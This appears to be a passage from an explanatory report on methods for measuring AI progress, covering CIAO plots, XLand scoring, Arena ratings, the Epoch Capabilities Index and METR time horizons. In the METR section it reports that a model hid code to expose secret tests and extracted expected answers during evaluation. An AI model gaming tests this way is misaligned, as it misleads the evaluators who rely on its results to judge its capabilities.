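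Relative fitness is also easy to misread. A strain that outcompetes its ancestor in a shared flask does not necessarily grow faster when grown alone. *The stagnation paradox* notes that Wikipedia once described the evolved populations as growing about 70% faster than their ancestor. When grown separately, the evolved populations produced fewer but larger cells than the ancestor. Beating an ancestor shows that a system has improved at that contest, and any wider claim needs a separate test.

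### Predators and prey that evolve together

Lenski's bacteria live in a constant environment. In simulated co-evolution, two populations evolve against each other, such as pursuers and the evaders they try to catch. If both improve at the same rate, the pursuers' success stays level. It also stays level if neither improves, or if both keep abandoning old strategies and rediscovering them later. We can't tell these cases apart from a plot of success against current opponents.

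Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a solution in 1995. They saved the best pursuers and evaders from every generation and tested each generation's best against opponents from all earlier generations. They showed the results in a triangular grid called a CIAO plot, for "current individual versus ancestral opponents", with the current generation along one axis, the opponent's generation along the other, and each square shaded to show the result.

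Suppose pursuers from generation 300 catch half of the evaders from their own generation, as pursuers from generation 100 did. If they also catch 75% of the evaders from generation 200 and 90% of those from generation 100, both pursuers and evaders have improved. If they instead catch 80% of the evaders from generation 200 but only 20% of those from generation 100, they have lost the ability to deal with an old strategy. On the full plot of pursuer generations against evader generations, steady progress appears as a smooth gradient and cycling as stripes.

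Cycling has been the more common outcome in such experiments. Breeding individuals against an archive of old opponents more reliably improves their results against that archive, but in some experiments they then lost to individuals bred without an archive. Beating every ancestor is therefore good evidence of progress along one line of descent but weaker evidence of general strength. An AI company that tests each new model only against its own earlier models faces the same limitation, and should also test against other companies' models.

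### Progress across generated tasks: XLand

In 2021 DeepMind researchers had to measure progress while both the tasks and the opponents were changing. They trained agents in XLand, software that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. A typical goal is to hold a yellow sphere or to stay out of an opponent's sight, and an agent earns reward for every moment it meets its goal. The training software kept producing new tasks to suit the agents' current abilities.

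Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, gave up on average reward because the highest possible reward differs greatly from task to task, so tasks with large rewards dominate the average. Suppose the best known reward is 400 in one game and 40 in another. An agent that earns 300 in the first and 0 in the second averages 150. An agent that earns 240 and 40 averages only 140, although it has mastered the game at which the other fails. Scoring agents by their worst task doesn't work either, because a single impossible task would give every agent zero.

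The researchers first divided an agent's reward in each game by the reward of the best mixture of agents they had trained so far. In the example, the scores become 0.75 and 0 for one agent and 0.6 and 1 for the other. They then sorted each agent's scores from lowest to highest and recorded the score at every percentile from 0 to 50, which gives 51 numbers. These range from the agent's score on its worst task, at percentile 0, to its median score, at percentile 50. If the scores are zero up to the 8th percentile, the agent fails completely on about 8% of tasks.

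One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as well at every percentile up to the median and better at one or more. Stooke and colleagues left out the higher percentiles so that excellence on a minority of tasks could not make up for failure on the rest. This rule leaves many pairs of agents unranked. For example, an agent with 0.2 at the 10th percentile and 0.6 at the median is neither better nor worse than one with 0.1 and 0.9. The researchers accept this, and say that their aims can't be expressed in a single number because those aims don't put all agents in one order. Somebody who needs a single number could track one percentile, but choosing the 10th over the median means deciding how much an agent's worst tasks matter. Choosing a type of mean involves the same decision.

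The scores also depend on how well other agents do. If a better agent raises the best known reward in the first game from 400 to 800, the score of an unchanged agent that earns 300 drops from 0.75 to 0.375. Anyone charting progress would have to recalculate every earlier agent's scores with the latest divisors. For evaluation, however, the researchers used a fixed set of 11,746 tasks, which combined 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven fixed co-players, including one that never moved and one that moved at random. They added a new co-player from each generation of training to a separate validation set, much as Cliff and Miller used ancestral opponents. The final agent earned some reward on every evaluation task that people could solve.

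### Ratings from users' votes

The best-known ratings of language models come from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to calculate the ratings. A 100-point lead means users should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. The method needs no answer key and has no maximum score, and users supply new prompts every day.

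Such a rating still needs a lot of maintenance, as Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows. Arena still counts old votes on models that their developers have withdrawn, because those votes help to place the models that remain. The more often a model appears, the less weight Arena gives each of its battles, so that heavily tested models don't dominate the fit. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two. The answer on the left had an advantage in these comparisons, as did models from the company whose model had handled the earlier part of the chat. Arena now corrects for both biases in the fit. It warned that some published scores would shift slightly as it added the votes from earlier months.

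Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents by what happens while people use them, such as whether users download the resulting files or express disapproval. In October it changed one of these measures. The old version scored how quickly an agent recovered after a failed command, so an agent that never made a mistake got no credit. The new version scores how rarely commands fail. This is clearly better, but the change moved many models' scores, so Arena plans to recalculate past scores with the new definition and publish them.

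*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena. The researchers chose the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, so losing the same number at random would rarely matter. The result is a good reason to ignore tiny leads, but it gives little reason to doubt the much larger gaps between models released years apart.

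Changes in the voters and their prompts are a bigger problem for comparisons over long periods. An old model's rating depends mostly on what people asked when it was new. If users now bring harder prompts, the rating gap between the same two models may be wider than it was. If users can't tell which of two expert-level answers is right, the gap between strong models will shrink. Developers can also tune models to win votes. Arena could measure some of this drift by bringing back two old models with downloadable weights and checking whether users still prefer one over the other as often as before.

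### Test cases as opponents

Elo's formula can also rate models against questions, counting a correct answer as a win for the model and a failure as a win for the question. *AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rated models and individual test cases this way on six datasets covering images, language, programming and driving. Every model and test case started at 1500, and its rating rose or fell with its results. The approach closely resembles item response theory.

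On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet (2012) ended with a rating of 1586 and ConvNeXt-Large (2022) with 2035. The formula gives AlexNet a 48% chance of naming the object in a picture rated 1600, and ConvNeXt-Large a 92% chance. Sun and colleagues also use the ratings to define a distance to mastery, the number of points a model must gain to reach a chosen success rate on the hardest test case. The best AI model was 233 points short of a 50% chance of success on the hardest driving scenario, and a human driver was 21 points short.

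These distances are less certain than they look. If every model fails a question, the results show only that it is too hard for all of them, and its exact rating depends on the starting value and on how many models attempted it. The question may also have a wrong answer key, like some questions in MMLU, one of the six datasets. The best model was 669 points short of a 90% chance of answering the hardest MMLU question correctly, and part of that gap could be due to an error in the answer key.

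The ratings put models in almost the same order as their average scores, which is unsurprising because every model took every test. Ratings are more useful when models take different tests, but Sun and colleagues rated models separately on each dataset. A rating of 2035 on ImageNet can't be compared with a 2035 on MMLU, so the system produces six scales and no overall number.

The programming contest website Codeforces rates people and problems on a common scale. After a contest, it gives each problem a difficulty rating, set so that a person with the same rating has a 50% chance of solving it. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) treats each model as another contestant and finds the rating that best explains which problems it solved. A model that solves 75% of problems rated 2000 gets about 2190, and so does one that solves 25% of problems rated 2380. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation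 on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) uses the same method because it allows comparisons between studies that used different problems.

The anchor here is a population of people, which can drift too. If many contestants started using AI help, more of them would solve each problem, so a problem of the same difficulty would receive a lower rating. *ALE-Bench* (2025), which uses long optimisation contests from another site, recommends reporting a model's average performance instead of a contest-style rating, because under that site's rules one exceptional result can raise a rating disproportionately.

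### Keeping old systems runnable

With chess programs, frozen bacteria and archived pursuers, people measure progress by keeping the old competitors in working order and testing the new ones against them. For an AI model, this means saving the weights along with the harness, tools and settings. Outsiders can't do this when a company offers a model only through its own servers, so the company would have to keep the old version available to evaluators.

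The same precaution applies to the tasks. In *DataTrace* (2026), one AI system generates data analysis problems and another tries to solve them. If the solver wins more often, it may have improved, or the generator may be producing easier problems. *DataTrace* treats ratings as directly comparable only when models face the same tasks with the same tools, prompt, budget and starting rating. To show which side is improving faster, it calls for replaying a fixed set of problem plans, so that changes in the generator can't affect the solver's results.

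## Fitting systems and benchmarks on one ability scale

Even when old models still run, nobody tests every model on every benchmark. Most combinations of model and benchmark have no score, and many pairs of models have no benchmark in common. Chess ratings handle the same problem by comparing players through shared opponents. Item response theory compares students who took different exams by estimating student ability and question difficulty together. Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) this way, treating AI models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions.

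### One number for a model, two for a benchmark

Each model has a capability, C, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%, and a more capable model should score higher. The log-odds of success are α × (C − D), so each extra point of capability adds α to the log-odds. This is Elo's formula with a benchmark as the opponent, except that the slope α varies by benchmark instead of being the same for every opponent, so a point of ECI makes more difference on some benchmarks than on others.

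Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

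The last row gives the number of ECI points between scores of 20% and 80%, which is their difference in log-odds, 2.77, divided by the slope. A benchmark whose tasks range from easy to very hard has a shallow slope, because models' scores rise gradually as their ability increases. If the tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and the benchmark separates similar models well but saturates sooner.

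The slope also determines how much a benchmark influences each model's score. Near an ECI of 145, one more point of capability adds about five percentage points on ARC-AGI and two on WeirdML, so an ARC-AGI result gives a more precise estimate of a model's capability. At 160, the expected scores are 96% on ARC-AGI and 76% on WeirdML, and one more point adds only 0.9 percentage points on ARC-AGI but 1.4 on WeirdML. The fit therefore gives the most influence to the benchmarks that best separate the models in question, without Epoch AI setting weights by hand, which the designer of an average must do.

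### Linking a new benchmark by hand

In the earlier example with systems A, B and C, one shared system was enough to link two tests in log-odds. That link assumed the ratio between two systems' odds is the same on both tests, which in this formula means the tests have equal slopes. If slopes can differ, a new benchmark has two unknown values, and the evaluator needs at least two systems with known capabilities to find them.

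Suppose that systems with capabilities of 150 and 155 score 30% and 41% on a new benchmark. Their log-odds are −0.847 and −0.364. Five points of capability added 0.483, so the slope is 0.483 / 5, or about 0.097. Log-odds are zero when capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The weaker system is 0.847 below zero, which is 8.8 points of capability at this slope, so the difficulty is about 158.8. If a later system scores 60%, its log-odds are 0.405, which puts its capability 4.2 points above the difficulty, at about 163.

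The answer changes a good deal if the stronger linking system does slightly better or worse.

| Score of the system at 155 | Slope | Difficulty | Later system's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 0.063 | 163.4 | 169.9 |
| 41% | 0.097 | 158.8 | 163.0 |
| 45% | 0.129 | 156.6 | 159.7 |

On a 100-question benchmark, a score near 41% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so chance alone could produce any of these rows. Yet the later system moves by ten points, even though its 60% is the same each time.

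The link is fragile because the two linking systems are close together, so a small error in one score changes the slope a lot. The later system is also above both on the scale, and the error grows with the distance. If the weaker linking system had been at 140 and had scored 14%, the same errors in the other score would put the later system between 160.6 and 166.0, a range about half as wide. Every new record-holder has this problem, because all the older systems that could link a new benchmark to the scale are weaker. Evaluators can reduce the problem by testing the record-holder on several benchmarks, each with many linking systems spread over a wide range of ability.

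### Fitting the whole grid at once

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the method behind the index. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after excluding models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which used consistent settings, and others came from outside sources, which often used different harnesses for different models.

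The fit estimates 255 numbers, consisting of a capability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares program then adjusted all the numbers together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The fit doesn't use models' release dates or the amount of computation used to train them, so Ho and colleagues did not build in the rise in capability over time that they found.

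The scores alone can't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them, and so the predictions, unchanged. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

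With one capability number per model, the fit explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. That is quite good for such a simple formula, but these are the same scores the formula was fitted to. The result shows that a single number summarises a model's known results fairly well, but predicting unseen results is harder. The averages also leave out benchmarks with 25 or fewer scores, and every new benchmark starts with few scores.

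The errors have a pattern too. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the companies optimise their models for different things. A model that specialises in this way will get a different capability estimate depending on which benchmarks it was tested on.

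Faulty answer keys cause another misfit, because the formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model's score approaches 100%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 40 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 98%. If errors in the answer key cap scores at 93%, the fit compensates by lowering its estimate of the model's capability or by changing its estimate of the benchmark's slope or difficulty.

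### Why new benchmarks look too hard

Ho and colleagues think that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well. Suppose the best model so far has a capability of 150 and a new benchmark has a slope of 0.1. The model should score 4.7% if the benchmark's difficulty is 180 and 0.7% if it is 200. On a 50-question test that is a difference of two questions, so the results are weak evidence about which difficulty is right. Low scores rule out an easy benchmark but put hardly any upper limit on its difficulty.

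This could distort the top of the scale. If a new model scores 20% on a benchmark whose difficulty is overestimated, the model's ability may be overestimated too, and the estimate may fall when other models' results lower the benchmark's difficulty. The size of the error depends on the model's other results. If it already has scores on ten well-understood benchmarks, one new test will not change its estimate much.

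Ho and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness of using whole benchmarks instead of individual questions. If somebody split a benchmark into two similar halves, the fit would count them as two benchmarks and give the same questions about twice the influence. Question-level data would prevent this, but for many benchmarks only the overall score is available. Designers who use this method don't have to choose weights, but they still have to decide what counts as a separate benchmark.

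### The Bayesian version of 2026

The error bars in the Rosetta Stone paper show how far one model's capability can move before the fit becomes 5% worse. They are a reasonable check on sensitivity, but they don't give a probability. For the index, Epoch AI later calculated an interval for each model from the spread of results across 500 resampled versions of the data. In November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian model. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change was made to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly.

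A Bayesian analysis starts with assumptions about which values are plausible, called priors, and revises them using the data. Epoch AI chose weak priors, under which every capability and difficulty within a very wide range is equally likely. Slopes must be positive, so a more capable model always has a higher expected score. The data determine how much slopes vary between benchmarks.

Some benchmarks produce more erratic results than others, so each also has its own noise level. The prior for a typical benchmark centres on noise of about 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%. The noise shrinks toward the ends of the scale, to 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%.

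The computation then produces thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and values that fit the scores well appear more often. A model's ECI is its average capability across these sets. Its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those capabilities, and under the statistical model's assumptions there is a 90% chance that the true value lies inside.

Epoch AI can find the chance that one model is more capable than another by counting the share of sets in which it scores higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Readers could not calculate these figures from the two models' separate intervals, because errors in two models' scores are often correlated. If a benchmark both models were tested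 on is harder than it seemed, both scores should be higher, and the gap between them may hardly change.

Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after rescaling every benchmark to run from 0 to 100%. All of a qualifying model's scores then count, including those near 0 or 100%. The rule makes sense because scores near the limits add little information about a model's ability, but it also means that the index constantly needs harder tests. The formula predicts that a model with an ECI of 174 would score about 91% on WeirdML and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, so neither score would be likely to count toward the required four. The index can't use Arena's ratings to fill the gap, because the formula needs scores with a minimum and a maximum.

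The probability distribution that Epoch AI uses for scores can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch records a score of 100% as 99.9% and a score of 0% as 0.1%. Soon after Epoch switched to a Bayesian method, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of these replacement values affects the results.

Suppose a model gets everything right on a benchmark with noise of 10 percentage points. Under the formula, if Epoch AI recorded the result as 99.99% instead of 99.9%, the evidence for an expected score of 99% over one of 90% would become about 145 times as strong, even though the model's answers would be the same. A test of 41 questions can't distinguish such values, since a system with a 98% chance on each question gets all 41 right 44% of the time. The effect on a published ECI may be small if the model has plenty of results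 in the middle of the range, but it is likely to grow as benchmarks saturate. A likelihood based on the number of questions answered correctly would avoid the problem.

### Anchors and current readings

Like the original fit, the Bayesian fit doesn't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Epoch AI fixes both on the published scale by always setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 150. The conversion is linear. In the Rosetta Stone paper, for example, the two models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so 0.84 of the paper's units equal 20 ECI points. GPT-4 is 0.21 units, or 5 points, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its ECI is about 125.

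The anchors have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. An earlier table from Epoch AI gave GPT-5 its own interval, from 147.3 to 156.3, around the same central value of 150. When Epoch AI removed that interval, the uncertainty about GPT-5 became part of the uncertainty about how far other models are from it.

A selection from the table that Epoch AI used in September 2026, before the Bayesian switch, gives an idea of the scale.

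| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

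The intervals are narrowest between the two anchors and wider on either side. The leading models' scores often differ by less than the width of their intervals. In the same table, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7 and Claude Opus 5 has 161.6, a difference too small to rank them.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, scored a record 174. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

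Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. The estimate comes from a straight line fitted to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that held the record when they were released, up to Claude Fable 5. Extended to the week of Fable 5.2's release, the line reaches 168, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is about five months ahead of the line and at the upper end of that interval. One such result isn't enough to show that the trend has changed. Fable 5.2's score was also calculated with a newer method than the scores used to fit the line, although Bogaart and colleagues say that the switch moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

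### Do old scores stay put?

The index meets the continuity requirement only approximately, because Epoch AI refits the whole grid with every new result. It warns that values may shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed. Epoch AI published the scores of the 147 models in an early version of the index, so some of them can be compared with their September 2026 values.

| Model | Early version | September 2026 | Change |
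|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.7 | 126.5 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | 137.5 | +1.3 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 | +1.0 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 99.9 | 93.9 | −6.0 |

The scores of well-known models hardly changed, but Kimi K2's rose by the equivalent of five months of frontier progress. New results for Kimi K2 itself may explain much of that rise, in which case it is a correction that a good index should make. Scores for weak, old models are the least stable. Epoch AI's *Baichuan2-13B* gives that 2023 model an ECI of 92, while the September table gives it 102.6.

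Recent scores also change. GPT-6 Astra's score was originally 166 but had risen to 169 by November. Subtracting the old score from Fable 5.2's 174 gives a lead of 8 points instead of 5. A list of record scores as first announced mixes several slightly different scales, so a chart of progress should take all its values from one fit and give the date of that fit.

If Epoch AI froze the values of its old benchmarks, as the OECD at first does with old PISA questions, scores based on those benchmarks would not change. But any mistake in an early difficulty estimate would then remain in the series, just as an old error remained in the US price index after 1985. Early mistakes are likely because each new benchmark has so few results, so refitting everything seems the better choice for now.

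### Do other systems affect a model's score?

Adding or removing other systems can also change a model's ECI. In the worked link, the later system dropped from 163 to 159.7 because another system did better on the new benchmark. A change in an anchor's estimated capability can shift all the other models' scores at once. On the Rosetta Stone scale, a model with a capability of 3.65 would have an ECI of 173.8. If new results raised the capability of GPT-5, one of the anchors, from 2.65 to 2.70, the other model's ECI would drop to 171.3 even with no new information about it.

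This is still a milder problem than with z-scores or win rates, which compare a model directly with the others in the pool. In the index, other systems affect a model's score only by helping to estimate the difficulties, the slopes and the positions of the anchors. If the formula were exactly right, these estimates would stabilize as results accumulated, and adding more systems would change the scores less and less.

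The formula is only approximate, however, because models have different strengths. If mostly Claude models take a new programming benchmark, it will look easier than it would with a broader group, and another company's model will get less credit for the same score. A varied set of linking systems will fix this, for the same reason that it improves a link between two tests, but more results from the same group will not.

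Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's code. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference page on the organisation, the company's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the company's scores are not directly comparable with the public index, even though both use the same formula.

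## Using human working time or paid work as the unit

Evaluators can compare scores from unconnected tests by expressing them in a unit from outside the tests, such as an hour of skilled human work. If one laboratory finds that its system can handle two-hour programming tasks, and another finds that a different system can handle four-hour ones, readers can compare the results even if the laboratories have no tasks or systems in common. Nordhaus used such a unit when he measured computers against a person calculating by hand.

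Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this capability anchoring. The evaluator estimates how hard each task is for AI systems and how able each system is, as in item response theory, then works out how difficulty depends on some outside feature of the tasks, such as the time people need for them. A system's score is the value of that feature at which the system should succeed half the time. This method depends on a stable relationship between the feature and difficulty. If two-hour tasks are much harder for AI in one suite than in another, a two-hour score represents a different level of ability in each.

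### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a system is expected to complete with a given probability. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The newsletter Understanding AI describes one that takes human programmers about eight hours, in which they speed up a tool for trade executions with custom graphics-chip code while keeping all its functions.

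METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so it is two hours if one person takes one hour and another takes four. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempt each task. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

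METR then runs each AI system six times on every task and checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by b. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the log-odds are zero, which is 2^(a/b). For example, with time in minutes, a = 4.14 and b = 0.6, the horizon is about two hours.

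| Human time for the task | Expected success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same system has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes and a 99% horizon of 36 seconds. METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% one, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

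This is the ECI's formula with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI has to estimate difficulty from the scores of AI systems, whereas METR can time people on a new task before any AI attempts it. METR's standard method also fits a separate curve for each system, so adding or removing other systems doesn't change a system's horizon, though it can change its ECI score.

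### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours are how long the task takes a person, not how long the AI works on it. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write the code in one go.

The people METR timed were skilled but knew little about the project, much like new hires or freelancers. Someone familiar with the code would probably finish sooner, so a two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

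When a system has a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks, its chance of success still varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a system's runs on the same task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Evaluators therefore learn much less from repeating a task than from adding a new one.

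METR counts work as a single long task only if its parts are connected. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system can be a single long task, because each fix can reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

METR also measures the horizon on a narrow range of work. It found similar exponential growth in other domains but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic grading. In METR's own studies, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole.

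### How new tasks moved old scores

METR published the first version of its time horizon measure in March 2025. On its 170 tasks, the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. METR also revised 53 tasks, some because the instructions were confusing or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31.

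| Model | Horizon, first version | Horizon, version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

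GPT-5's horizon rose from 26 to 61 times that of the March 2023 GPT-4, although neither model had changed. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new tasks and random noise. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had a fairly small effect. Most of the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals. That is only mildly reassuring, because those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share 155 tasks.

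METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. To cover the whole period since 2019, it combined the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones for later models. The combined trend has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before, but for models released since 2023 the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Combining the horizons this way assumes that a one-hour horizon represents the same ability in both suites, and the drop in GPT-4's scores is a reason to doubt that. If the older models' scores would have dropped as much, the combined trend should be slightly steeper.

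### Running out of long tasks

A scale in hours has no upper limit, but the suite of tasks used to measure it does. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave 40 hours as the 80th percentile. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take that figure literally, partly because the human times for long tasks were more often guesses than the times for short tasks.

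In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

Cheating made another model's horizon hard to measure. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on its standard harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. An evaluator can count such a run as a success or a failure, or leave it out, and METR found that the horizon depended heavily on its method of detecting and treating these runs.

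On November 20, 2026, METR released a new version of its task suite, adding tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Kinniment and colleagues also describe how they modelled an index called MCI.

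A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is in line with version 1.1's results of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If experts tend to overestimate long tasks more than short ones, the measured horizons of recent models will be too long and the trend too steep. The new suite also makes Cotra's forecast hard to score. A 40-hour working week would be at the top of the predicted range, but Cotra made the prediction when METR was using a different suite.

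The update also includes open-ended tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, after rating every model clearly below it a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz said that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and METR has only a few of them, so they give little basis for a trend.

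### Does human time measure difficulty for AI?

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve that could bend but never fall. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere.

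Suppose that, on some scale of difficulty for AI, a three-minute task scores 5.0, a 30-minute task 5.2 and a five-hour task 8.0. A system needs to improve by only 0.2 to raise its horizon from three minutes to 30, but by 2.8 to raise it from 30 minutes to five hours. Both gains are tenfold, so they look the same size on METR's chart. By METR's figures, the horizon doubled 5.9 times between the March 2023 GPT-4 and GPT-5, and 3.1 of those doublings lie within the flat region between three and 30 minutes.

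To check whether the curve was an improvement, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to about four-fifths of the task families and used it to predict results on the rest. It beat the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the finding matters more for the history of the trend than for today's leading models.

Their model also estimates each system's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched the horizons on METR's chart almost exactly, even more closely than the horizons from their own improved curve. So METR's chart seems to be a good measure of ability with a slightly mislabeled axis.

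The relationship can fail in other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time poorly predicted AI success on video understanding tasks, and a later study with the same result across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. They also see no reason to assume that tasks longer than those in version 1.1, which took up to about 30 hours, will stay on the straight line. Evaluators would need to redraw the curve for each new suite.

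### How accurate are the hours?

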